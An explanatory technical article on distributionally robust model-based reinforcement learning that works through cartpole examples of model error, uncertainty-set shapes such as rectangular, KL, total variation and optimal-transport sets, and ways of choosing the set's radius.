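# Distributionally robust model-based reinforcement learning in large state spaces

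## Why a policy trained on a model can fail in the real system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the model-based form, the program first learns to predict how a system responds to actions, then uses those predictions to plan. Distributionally robust model-based reinforcement learning assumes that the predictions are somewhat wrong and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result when the errors stay within a stated limit. This matters most where trials on the real system are slow, costly or dangerous, so that most of the learning happens in a simulator. Many such systems have large state spaces, meaning more possible situations than anyone could list.

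### The basic vocabulary

The example throughout is cartpole, a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.

| Term | Meaning | In Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation at one time step | Cart position and speed, pole angle and angular velocity |
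| Action, a | What the controller can do | Push left or push right |
| Reward, r(s,a) | A number earned at each step, here between 0 and 1 | 1 while the pole is up, 0 once it has fallen |
| Policy, π | The rule that picks an action in each state | "Push towards the side the pole leans to" |
| Transition kernel, P | The rule giving the probability of each next state after each state and action | The mechanics of cart and pole, plus random disturbances |
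| Discount factor, γ | A number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay | At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 |

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from state s. A policy that keeps the pole up forever has value 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps that matter to the sum.

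Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the best policy it reads

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their tutorial. At γ = 0.99, about 460 passes bring an error of 100 down to 1. So planning is routine when the kernel is known and the states fit in a table. Cartpole already strains the second condition: a grid with 100 points for each of its four numbers has 100 million cells.

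### Learning a model, and three ways of getting data

In practice the kernel is unknown. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly from experience, without estimating the kernel. Model-based methods estimate it from data and then plan as if the estimate were correct. Chi and colleagues consider it an advantage of model-based methods that one learned model can serve new tasks without going back to the data. An explicit kernel is also convenient for robustness because it can be varied directly.

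How accurate the estimate can be depends on how the data are collected. The most favorable setting is generative model access, where the learner chooses any state and action and a simulator returns a next state. In Cartpole, the learner could set the pole at any angle and speed, however unlikely, and observe the effect of one push. It can spread its queries evenly or concentrate them where its estimate is most uncertain.

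In the offline setting, the dataset is fixed, so no such choice is possible. An earlier controller produced the data, and if it worked well, the data includes many states where the pole is nearly upright and very few where it leans steeply. A new policy that leans the pole further reaches states where the model was trained on little data. The common defence is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data rarely covers.

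In the online setting, the learner interacts with the system live and can collect data it lacks, but it can only reach the relevant states by taking actions from a starting state. It has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against earning reward with familiar ones, and failed attempts on a physical cart cause real falls.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

If the data come from a simulator but the policy will run on a real cart, two separate errors can cause the policy to fail.

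One gap, between the learned model and the simulator, is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. When the states fit in a table, the learner samples N next states for each state and action and uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. The error in each frequency falls roughly as 1/√N. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023) proved a comparable result for continuous states in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*. Their algorithm always queries the state and action where its model's uncertainty is greatest. With high probability, the model's prediction error shrinks uniformly across all states and actions as the queries accumulate.

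The other gap is between the simulator and the real system, and more simulator queries don't reduce it. If the simulated hinge has no friction, even a million queries will only produce an accurate model of a cart without friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists effects that simulators leave out. Battery voltage drops under load, which reduces motor torque. Contact friction changes with speed, and motor electronics add delays of hundreds of microseconds. Parts also wear, so a simulator that once matched the robot may no longer do so months later. Ramesh and colleagues make the same point about self-driving, where road conditions and tyre pressure vary over time and no simulator can represent every such variable precisely.

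If the data come from the real system, the estimation error is the difference between the model and that system, and the second gap appears only if the system changes after the data are collected.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap", which is the difference between the model and the real system, from the "performance gap", which is the difference in one policy's total reward between the two. They argue that removing the reality gap is not feasible and also unnecessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences can still have a small performance gap.

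### How a small model error grows

How much reward can a slightly wrong model cost? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of the same policy under two kernels, the true P and the model P̂. Write V and V̂ for the two value functions, and D for the largest difference between them at any state. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves two terms:

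V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ (P − P̂)(s′) · V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′) · (V(s′) − V̂(s′)),

with each kernel averaged over the policy's actions in s.

The first term is the damage done at this step, where the model puts some probability on the wrong next states. The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Moving that share changes the expected value by at most TV times the range of V, and V runs from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The second term averages the differences at later states, none of which exceeds D. Taking TV as the model's largest error at any state and action gives

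D ≤ γ · TV/(1−γ) + γ · D, and therefore D ≤ γ · TV/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and TV = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, and the best possible value is 100. So if a model misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by almost a tenth of that maximum. The bound is this large because the horizon is long. At γ = 0.9, the same model error gives a bound of 0.09 and the best possible value is 10, so the estimate can be off by less than one per cent of the maximum.

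*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classical bound overcounts because it adds new error at every step, even for probability the model has already misplaced. The exact bound is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−TV)), or 9.0 in the example. The two bounds hardly differ for small errors, but at TV = 0.02 the classical bound is 198, which is meaningless on a scale of 100, and the exact bound is 66.

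A two-state example close to Cartpole proves that no better bound is possible. The pole is either upright or fallen, and each upright step earns a reward of 1. In the simulator, an upright pole stays upright forever, so its value with a discount factor of 0.99 is 100. On the real cart, a bump knocks the pole over with probability 0.001 per step, which lowers the value to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 91.0. The bump has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.989.

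So far we have compared the value of a single policy in the model and in the real system. Training on the model adds a second source of loss, because the model's estimates can be too low for the policy that is best in the real system and too high for the one that training selects. Lobel and Parr show that the selected policy falls short of the best by at most twice the bound, about 18 points here.

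These figures depend on the model's largest error anywhere, but the usual training methods minimise average error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that average error is the wrong target. A model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy optimiser will tend to find that transition because it cannot distinguish an overrated outcome from a good one. They instead train the model against a policy that searches for the largest disagreement between the model and the true environment. In their control experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs data from the true environment, so it cannot close the second gap, between simulator and reality, when only a simulator is available. If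 the two differ by 0.001 in total variation, even a perfect copy of the simulator can be 9 points out.

### The robust objective

Roboticists usually deal with the gap between simulator and reality in two ways. In system identification, they measure the real system and adjust the simulator's parameters, such as mass, friction and delay, to match it more closely. In domain randomisation, they train a single policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, so that it performs well on average across them.

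The robust approach replaces the average with a worst case. It starts from a nominal model P₀, which is the simulator or the model learned from it, and draws an uncertainty set 𝒰 around it: all kernels whose next-state distribution, at every state and action, lies within a distance ρ of the nominal one. The objective is

max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of V(s; π, P),

where V(s; π, P) is the value of policy π when P governs the transitions. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value. At ρ = 0 the set holds only the nominal model, and the problem is the ordinary one again.

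Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, interprets the formula as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy, then an adversary who sees it picks the most harmful kernel in the set. In the two-state Cartpole, with ρ = 0.001 in total variation, the adversary's best move is the stray bump, and the robust value of keeping the pole upright is 91.0. If the real kernel lies inside the set, the policy earns at least its robust value in the real system; otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

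Robust training can lower reward on the nominal model. Suppose one controller scores 100 in the simulator and 60 with a stiff hinge, while a gentler one scores 95 and 85. Ordinary training picks the first and robust training picks the second. If the real hinge is as smooth as the simulated one, the robust choice scores five points lower.

The objective looks much harder than the ordinary one, since every policy has its own worst kernel. What rescues it is a robust Bellman equation, in which the worst case over nearby distributions takes the place of the expected next value:

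V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over p of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) },

with p ranging over the distributions within ρ of P₀(·|s,a). The recursion is valid when the adversary may choose separately at each state and action, a condition known as rectangularity. Repeated passes converge at the same rate γ as before.

### Where the idea came from, and what "distributionally" adds

Work on uncertain kernels goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. By Iyengar's account, the early papers confined the kernel to a given polytope, did not explain how to construct one from data, and needed at least ten times as much computation as the ordinary problem. Two papers changed this. Iyengar's, whose journal version appeared in 2005, identified rectangularity as the condition behind the robust recursion. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (full version also 2005),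 Nilim and El Ghaoui found that robustness adds only a logarithmic factor to the computation for suitable sets of kernels. They also proved that in the discounted infinite-horizon problem it makes no difference whether the adversary fixes one kernel for good or changes it at every step, so the guarantee also covers changes during a run, such as a draining battery.

Both papers addressed estimation error. Their uncertainty sets are confidence regions around kernels estimated from historical data, so they shrink as data accumulate. Later work applied the same mathematics to the other gap. For example, *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) centers the set on the simulator's kernel and keeps its size fixed however many samples the learner draws.

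The word "distributionally" had a narrower meaning at first. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) considered a decision maker who has partial knowledge of how likely different parameter values are. Their policy maximises expected reward under the worst distribution over parameters consistent with this knowledge. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places this approach between the Bayesian approach, which needs a full prior, and the plain robust approach.

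Xu and Mannor also showed that their problem reduces to a standard robust one with a single uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the reason: if nature draws a new kernel at every step, the distribution over kernels matters only through its mean. A cart whose chance of a fatal bump is 0 or 0.002, decided by a fresh coin toss each step, behaves exactly like one with a constant chance of 0.001, and its value is 91.0. (A single toss at the start, kept for ever, would give 91.7, so the redrawing matters.)

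The word "distributionally" now mostly means that the set contains probability distributions over next states that are close to the nominal one by some statistical distance. Dann and colleagues object that such methods often need this set in advance, and that a learned model does not come with one. This is a strong objection when the gap is between simulator and reality, because we cannot learn from simulator data how far the real system differs from the simulator. Whoever chooses the set needs knowledge of the real system from another source.

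## Choosing which deviations to guard against

Training a robust policy requires describing the possible errors in advance, using an uncertainty set with a shape and a size. The shape comes first, because a radius such as ρ = 0.1 has no meaning without a choice of distance. Choosing the shape means deciding whether the dynamics can change in one state without changing in another, and whether to measure a change by how much the probabilities differ or by how far the next state is from the one the simulator predicted.

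### Rectangular sets

In an (s,a)-rectangular set 𝒰, the adversary can choose any permitted next-state distribution at each state and action, regardless of its choices elsewhere. For example, its choice for "push left at two degrees" doesn't restrict its choice for "push right at two degrees" or "push left at three degrees". Formally, 𝒰 is the Cartesian product of separate sets 𝒰(s,a). The set of all kernels within ρ of the nominal model at each state and action has this form.

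An s-rectangular set constrains the actions in each state jointly but treats different states separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies a common version that gives the adversary one budget per state. In each state, the distances from the nominal distributions, summed over the actions, may total at most κ. If the adversary uses the whole budget on "push left", it cannot change the distribution for "push right".

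The difference matters even with two actions. Suppose that a gust hits the pole from an unknown side, so that pushing left saves it with probability p and pushing right saves it with probability 1 − p. The adversary may choose any p from 0 to 1. A controller that always pushes the same way fails in the worst case, but one that tosses a fair coin saves the pole half the time for every p. This example, adapted from the 2026 lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise. An (s,a)-rectangular set would let the adversary make both pushes fail, so tossing a coin would not help. Such a set always has a best policy that never randomises.

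S-rectangular sets are less pessimistic than (s,a)-rectangular ones, and Ho and colleagues write that they typically lead to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. They also take more computation, because the planner has to solve a small game in every state to find the best action probabilities. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, it only computes one worst-case value per action and picks the action with the largest value.

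### Why rectangularity makes step-by-step planning valid

Value iteration updates each state separately. This works in ordinary planning because a policy can choose any action in one state without restricting its choice in any other.

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose a distribution independently in each state, as the controller does with actions. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a Markov decision process with the same states. Its action in each state is a choice among the permitted distributions, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. A kernel from the rectangular set is a policy in this second problem, so the standard theory of Markov decision processes applies, and a single kernel is the worst one from every starting state.

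Now suppose that the only unknown is the hinge's friction, which is either low or high and the same in every state. Each run includes a fast swing, which loses 10 points if friction is low, and a slow recovery, which loses 10 points if friction is high. A real cart therefore loses 10 points either way, and a policy that would otherwise score 100 has a true worst case of 90. But the robust Bellman equation minimizes over friction separately in each state, so it combines low friction in the swing with high friction in the recovery and gives a value of 80.

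The number 80 is the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Enlarging the set can only help the adversary, so the recursion gives a safe but pessimistic lower bound. More generally, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are the only convex sets that make the recursion exact for every reward function.

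### Why other sets are hard

An earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) proved that computing the true worst case directly, without the recursion, is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even when the policy is fixed. An efficient method would also solve a large class of famous problems that have no known efficient solution.

The proof in the 2026 notes, which comes from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, turns a route-finding puzzle into a robust evaluation problem:

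- There are n towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller moves between them at random and earns 1 on each visit to the home town.
- The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving a town must add up to 1, as always. The probabilities of the roads entering a town must add up to 1 as well, and this extra condition links the towns to one another.
- The adversary wants to keep the traveller away from home. Under the extra condition, the average round trip cannot take more than n steps.
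- The lowest conceivable value is therefore 1/(1−γⁿ). The adversary reaches it only if every round trip takes exactly n steps, which requires a route that visits each town once and returns home.

Computing the robust value would therefore also determine whether such a route exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The traveller makes no decisions here, so all the difficulty comes from the links between the adversary's choices.

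The result concerns general sets, but evaluating a policy can be easy for particular ones. If hinge friction is the only unknown, an engineer can run a fixed policy at twenty friction values and take the lowest score. Finding the best policy is harder because the recursion no longer applies and the best policy may need memory.

In the gust example, memory roughly doubles the controller's expected return. Suppose the wind always blows from the left or always from the right, the pole returns to the same critical state every second step, and each save earns a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, a controller that tosses a coin every time has an expected discounted return of 24.9. A controller that tosses once, sees what happens and then always makes the correct push gets 49.3. Memory brings no such advantage if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. A planner who uses such a set to represent a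 fixed but unknown parameter therefore loses the benefit of anything the controller could have learned about that parameter during the run.

### The cost: different friction in every state

A rectangular adversary may set the hinge friction high when the pole leans by two degrees, low at three degrees and high again at four. Real friction can vary with speed or temperature, but no hinge behaves like that. The policy then earns less reward because it is trained to guard against unrealistic dynamics.

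One way to detect the problem is to compare the robust value with the lowest score the same policy gets when each physical parameter stays fixed throughout a run. In the friction example, the robust value is 80 and the lowest fixed-parameter score is 90, and the gap of 10 is due to rectangularity. The gap is much smaller for disturbances that change from moment to moment, such as gusts of wind.

Several researchers have tried to limit the adversary while keeping planning efficient. One proposal, nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", allows the dynamics to depart from the nominal model at most k times in a run. The planner adds a count of past departures to the state. With k = 3 the count has four possible values, so the 100 million cells of the cartpole grid become 400 million. Rectangularity holds again on this larger state space. A wider class called k-rectangular sets extends the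 idea to other kinds of memory, for problems with a fixed number of steps.

The weakness is that the controller has to know when a deviation has happened. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that the sequence of states may not reveal this. For example, if a pole tips further than expected, the cause may be a stiff hinge or ordinary noise.

Another proposal, the factor model, builds the transition probabilities in every state from a few shared factors, so the adversary cannot change one state without changing others. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that these uncertainty sets allow efficient planning only if the reward does not depend on the next state. In that case, every policy has the same robust value as it would under the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model's set. They conclude that this seriously weakens the case for non-rectangular sets. A more promising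 way to reduce pessimism is to keep rectangularity and choose more carefully what the adversary may do within each state, starting with the choice of distance.

### Four ways to measure a deviation

In what follows, p₀ is the nominal distribution over next states at some state and action, and p is the distribution the adversary would substitute for it. Four measures of the distance between p and p₀ are the most common in the literature.

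| Distance | Definition | Can p include next states that p₀ rules out? |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) | Σ p(s′) · log( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ) | No, the cost is infinite |
| Chi-square divergence | Σ (p(s′) − p₀(s′))² / p₀(s′) | No, the cost is infinite |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences between p(s′) and p₀(s′) | Yes, at a cost equal to the probability moved |
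| Optimal transport | The smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn p₀ into p | Yes, at a cost equal to the probability moved times the distance |

KL, chi-square and total variation are all φ-divergences, which have the form Σ p₀(s′) · φ( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ). Here φ is zero when the ratio is 1 and grows as the ratio moves away from 1. These divergences compare the two probabilities of each next state and ignore how close the states are to one another. For example, a pole tilted one degree from upright and a pole lying on the floor count as equally different from an upright pole.

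Optimal transport takes into account how close states are to each other, which is why Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) chose it in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It compares two distributions by the lowest average cost of moving probability from the nominal next states to the new ones. The radius is then a distance between states, and the nominal and altered distributions do not need to share any next states.

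The choice of divergence matters in the two-state cartpole, whose simulator lacks the real cart's stray bump. Adding the bump changes the simulator by only 0.001 in total variation, but the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite because the simulator gives a fall zero probability. A KL set of any finite radius therefore excludes the bump and leaves the robust value at 100, although the real value is 91.0. The set adds no robustness, and the only visible sign of this is that the robust and ordinary results are identical.

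The problem disappears if the simulator includes the bump but gives it the wrong probability. If the simulated probability is 0.0001 and the real one is 0.001, the real distribution is about 0.0014 from the simulated one in KL, 0.0081 in chi-square and 0.0009 in total variation. So KL and chi-square sets suit errors in how often things happen, provided the simulator includes everything that can happen.

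### The Gaussian case

Physical simulators usually have continuous states, and a common model adds a little Gaussian noise to a predicted next state. Every next state is then possible in principle, so no distance is infinite, though distances can still be enormous.

Take a single coordinate, the pole angle in radians. The nominal next angle has mean m and standard deviation σ = 0.01. On the real cart the mean is d = 0.05 higher, which is about three degrees, and the noise is the same. For the KL divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at an angle x is

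( d·(x − m) − d²/2 ) / σ².

Under the real distribution, x − m is d on average, so the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²) = 0.0025/0.0002 = 12.5. A similar calculation gives a chi-square divergence of exp(d²/σ²) − 1 = e²⁵ − 1, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. Total variation is 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It comes to 0.988 because the two bell curves hardly overlap. The transport distance is d = 0.05, because all the probability has to move by that amount.

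The same shift gives very different numbers at other noise levels:

| Noise σ | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.988 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1,250 | more than 10¹⁰⁸⁵ | 1 (to many decimal places) | 0.05 |
| 0 (deterministic) | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.05 |

For a nearly deterministic simulator, this makes it hard to choose a sensible radius for KL, chi-square or total variation. A modest radius protects against almost nothing. The largest shift in the mean that a KL set of radius ρ permits is σ·√(2ρ), which is proportional to the noise's standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.01, a radius of ρ = 0.1 covers a shift of only 0.0045.

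A radius large enough to cover the shift also covers far too many other deviations. With a KL radius of 12.5, the adversary can make any event with a nominal probability above about four in a million certain to happen. If the simulator includes a bump that happens once in a thousand steps, the adversary can make it happen at every step. With a total variation radius of 0.988, the adversary can knock over an upright pole with probability 0.988 per step, so no policy can do anything useful, and the robust value drops to about 1.01 on a scale of 100.

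One fix is to add noise to the nominal model. At σ = 0.05, the same shift gives a KL divergence of only 0.5. But the planner then uses a model in which the cart moves more randomly than it really does, and may choose an overcautious policy for that reason alone.

Optimal transport avoids the conversion, but it limits only the average distance moved, so the adversary may leave most of the probability where it is and move a little of it very far. If the pole counts as fallen at 0.2 radians, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move a quarter of the probability straight from upright to fallen. Herremans and colleagues prevent this in their algorithm by limiting how far each predicted next state may move. With a limit of 0.05 per step, the adversary needs at least four steps to push an upright pole over, and the controller can respond in between.

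### Why KL, chi-square and total variation remain popular

Optimal transport requires a distance between states, and cartpole has no obvious choice of distance. Its state combines quantities measured in metres, metres per second, radians and radians per second, so someone has to decide how many centimetres of cart position are as serious as one degree of lean. The φ-divergences don't require a distance, so they also work when states are categories with no natural distance between them, such as the stages of a disease.

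They are also convenient to compute with, because each has a dual form that reduces the worst case over all distributions to an optimisation over one or two numbers. With KL and chi-square, the adversary can only reweight next states that the nominal model already produces, so samples from the simulator are enough to estimate the worst case. Ho and colleagues built specialised solvers for s-rectangular sets based on two φ-divergences and on two norms, one of which is closely related to total variation. The solvers run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and robust planning with them often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than ordinary planning.

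φ-divergences also have a statistical justification. When the only error comes from estimating a kernel from N observed transitions, *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a radius of order √(log(1/δ)/N) for a confidence level of 1 − δ. The case for φ-divergences is therefore strongest for estimation error in noisy systems whose states fit in a table, and weakest for the gap between a precise simulator and a real machine.

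### Sets for large state spaces

A separate ball around every state and action is hard to work with when the states cannot be listed. The cartpole grid, with two actions per cell, would need 200 million balls. Two constructions instead describe the whole set with a few components.

#### Sets factored by linear features

Suppose that a few basic distributions generate all the transitions:

P₀(s′|s,a) = u₁(s,a)·μ₁(s′) + … + u_d(s,a)·μ_d(s′).

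Each factor μᵢ is a distribution over next states. The features uᵢ(s,a) are known non-negative weights that add up to 1. In a d-rectangular set, the weights stay fixed, and the adversary may independently replace each μᵢ with any distribution within ρ of it. Operations researchers call sets of the same form r-rectangular.

For cartpole, the three factors might describe the pole settling, tipping left and tipping right. Each state-action pair has its own mixture of these factors. The adversary alters three distributions instead of 200 million, and each change affects every state whose mixture includes that factor.

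*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the worst version of each factor is the same for every state and action, which keeps planning simple. Given a value function V, the worst version of factor i is the one with the lowest average value, Σ μᵢ(s′)·V(s′), which doesn't depend on the current state or action. The robust Bellman equation therefore needs only d small minimisations per pass. The argument requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, as it does in this report. If the reward also depends on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

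Factored sets require every next-state distribution to be a mixture of the same few factors, which is a demanding assumption. A factor cannot be much wider than the distributions it helps to build, so a coordinate that ranges over an interval of length 1 with noise of σ = 0.01 needs roughly 100 factors. Four such coordinates need about 100 million, which eliminates the saving from using factors. Factored sets therefore suit systems with broad, overlapping outcomes better than precise mechanical ones.

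#### Mixtures of simulators

Li and colleagues start from K complete simulators P₁, …, P_K with different physical parameters. In each state the adversary chooses weights w₁, …, w_K that are non-negative and add up to 1, and the transition probabilities are the weighted average of the simulators:

𝒰(s) = { w₁·P₁(·|s,·) + … + w_K·P_K(·|s,·) : w in W },

where W contains the permitted weights. All the actions in a state share the same weights, so the set is s-rectangular. The link between actions comes from the simulators themselves, and nobody has to invent a budget for it.

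Their inventory example shows why this can be easier to specify than a ball. A company runs a chain of warehouses, and customer demand follows a Poisson distribution with an uncertain rate. The state is the stock on hand and the orders on their way, and the action is the new order quantities. The company might use separate simulators for low-season, normal and peak demand, and allow any weighting of the three.

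Suppose instead that the company wanted a KL ball and knew that the daily rate could be up to 5 customers higher than assumed. Li and colleagues warn that the same difference in rate can produce very different KL divergences. For a single warehouse, the divergence is λ₁·log(λ₁/λ₀) − λ₁ + λ₀, where λ₀ is the assumed rate and λ₁ the real one. An increase from 100 to 105 customers gives a divergence of 0.12, while an increase from 1 to 6 gives 5.8. With the mixture set, the company can enter the demand rates directly, without converting them to a divergence.

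The other main example is a drone in changing wind. The state is its position and velocity, the action is the desired acceleration, and the wind adds its own acceleration. Weather records supply a nominal distribution of wind conditions, and the adversary may choose any distribution within a φ-divergence ball around it. The divergence compares distributions of wind, so very small noise in the drone's motion no longer inflates the radius. The planner draws K wind conditions from the nominal distribution and builds one simulator for each. Under smoothness assumptions, the error from using only K conditions falls as 1/√K. The number of conditions required grows polynomially with the number of wind parameters and does not depend on how many states the drone has. The planning algorithm only draws samples from each simulator, so it never needs to store the set.

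Mixture sets have three weaknesses. First, they are rectangular, so the weights may differ in every state. This is realistic for gusts but too pessimistic for a drone of unknown mass, which the adversary can make heavy at one height and light at the next. Second, they can't represent an effect that none of the K simulators models, such as a worn propeller. Third, mixing two simulators doesn't average their parameters. An equal mixture of a light pole and a heavy pole behaves like one or the other at random, so if a pole of medium weight is the hardest to balance, it needs its own simulator.

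### Matching the set to the mismatch

Which deviations to guard against depends mostly on how the nominal model is likely to be wrong. It may be wrong in several ways at once, and the designer then has to decide which would do the most damage.

| Likely mismatch | Suitable set | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Transition frequencies estimated from limited data, in a table of states | KL, chi-square or total variation ball at each state and action | KL and chi-square exclude next states that never occurred in the data |
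| Known events with wrong probabilities, such as a bump that is more common than simulated | KL or chi-square ball | No protection against events missing from the simulator |
| A rare event missing from the simulator, such as a sudden fall | Total variation ball | The adversary may send the system to any state, however implausible |
| A small offset in a nearly deterministic simulator, such as a biased motor | Optimal transport, with a limit on each jump | Requires a meaningful distance between states |
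| A common cause that affects all actions in a state, such as a gust | s-rectangular set | The best policy may have to randomise |
| Uncertain physical parameters, such as demand rate, wind or friction | Mixture of K simulators | The parameters may change from state to state, and effects missing from every simulator stay missing |
| Errors in a few patterns shared by many states | d-rectangular set | Transitions must really be mixtures of a few factors |
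| A small number of departures per run, such as occasional faults | A set that limits the number of departures | The controller must be able to tell when one has happened |

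## Choosing how large a deviation to allow

For an uncertainty set of a given shape, the radius ρ determines how much protection the policy gets. Theorists usually take the radius as given. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines its uncertainty set with a "prescribed radius" and then studies how to learn the best policy for that set. Although a theorem can hold for every radius, training a policy requires a specific value, and a small change in that value can have a large effect.

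### How modest pessimism compounds

Suppose the cartpole controller earns 1 per step while the pole is up, and the pole falls for good with probability 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99, the value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. In a total variation set, the adversary can add ρ to the probability of a fall at every step, so the robust value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × (0.99 − ρ)).

| Radius ρ | Worst-case chance of a fall per step | Chance of staying up for 100 steps | Robust value |
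|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 50.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 33% | 47.9 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 13% | 33.6 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.2% | 14.4 |

The adversary moves five per cent of the probability at every step, which cuts the average time to a fall from 100 steps to about 17. As with model error, the damage grows with the horizon, so a radius has a small effect only if it is small compared with 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the same radius of 0.05 lowers the value from 9.2 to 6.5, a loss of 29 per cent, compared with 71 per cent at the longer horizon.

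### Confidence regions

If the data come from the real system, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard recipe. Converted to total variation, it is

ρ = √( log(S·A·2^S/δ) / (2n) ),

for a system with S states and A actions, where n counts the transitions observed from the state and action in question. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting set contains the real kernel.

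With two states, one action and 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 observed transitions give a radius of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 25,000. So after 1,000 transitions the guaranteed value is only 14.4, even if the estimated fall rate of one per cent is exactly right. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.003, so the radius is about sixteen times as large. The method for setting the radius does not account for how little the frequency of a rare event varies from sample to sample.

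The 2^S term greatly increases the number of transitions needed when the state space is large. On the cartpole grid with 100 million cells, a radius of 0.05 would require about 14 billion transitions from every state-action pair.

One solution is to estimate fewer distributions. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) puts the ball only around the distribution of a disturbance, as in the drone example, so the whole state space needs only one radius.

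Neural models need a different calculation. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the KL divergence averaged over the dataset. For Gaussian models, it derives a radius of order (D·d²/N) · log(D·d/δ), where N is the number of transitions, D the number of distinct state-action pairs among them and d the dimension of the state. The result assumes many transitions from each pair. In continuous data hardly any pair occurs twice, so D is close to N and the radius barely shrinks as N grows. The paper also replaces the limit with a penalty of fixed weight, which removes the radius from the updates, but the user then has to tune the weight.

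If the data come from a simulator, enough queries shrink the radius almost to zero, and the set ends up excluding the real cart.

### Bayesian sets

In their Bayesian method, Petrik and Russell update a prior distribution over transition probabilities with data, then draw 1,000 samples from the updated distribution for each state and action. They take the smallest ball around the mean that contains all but a fraction δ/(S·A) of the samples. An informative prior, such as a known form for customer demand, can make this ball much smaller than the standard confidence region.

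They argue that even this ball is larger than necessary. A confidence region gives valid lower bounds for every policy and every value function at once, but the planner needs a bound only for the value function it ends up with. The set therefore only has to contain some distribution whose expected next value, under that value function, is no higher than the real distribution's, even if it doesn't contain the real distribution itself.

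Their algorithm, RSVF, uses this weaker condition. It plans with a small set, enlarges the set until the bound is safe for the resulting value function, and plans again. This loop may never end, so the algorithm can fall back on the Bayesian ball after a fixed number of rounds.

In a test with one transition to five possible next states, Petrik and Russell allowed the lower bound to fail 5 per cent of the time. Across 200 simulated datasets, it never failed with the confidence regions or the Bayesian balls, and it failed 5 per cent of the time with RSVF, as intended. In two complete decision problems, the bound never failed with any of the three methods, so even RSVF was too cautious there.

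A prior can also express an engineer's doubts about the real hinge, but simulator data cannot resolve them.

### Physical tolerances and perturbed simulators

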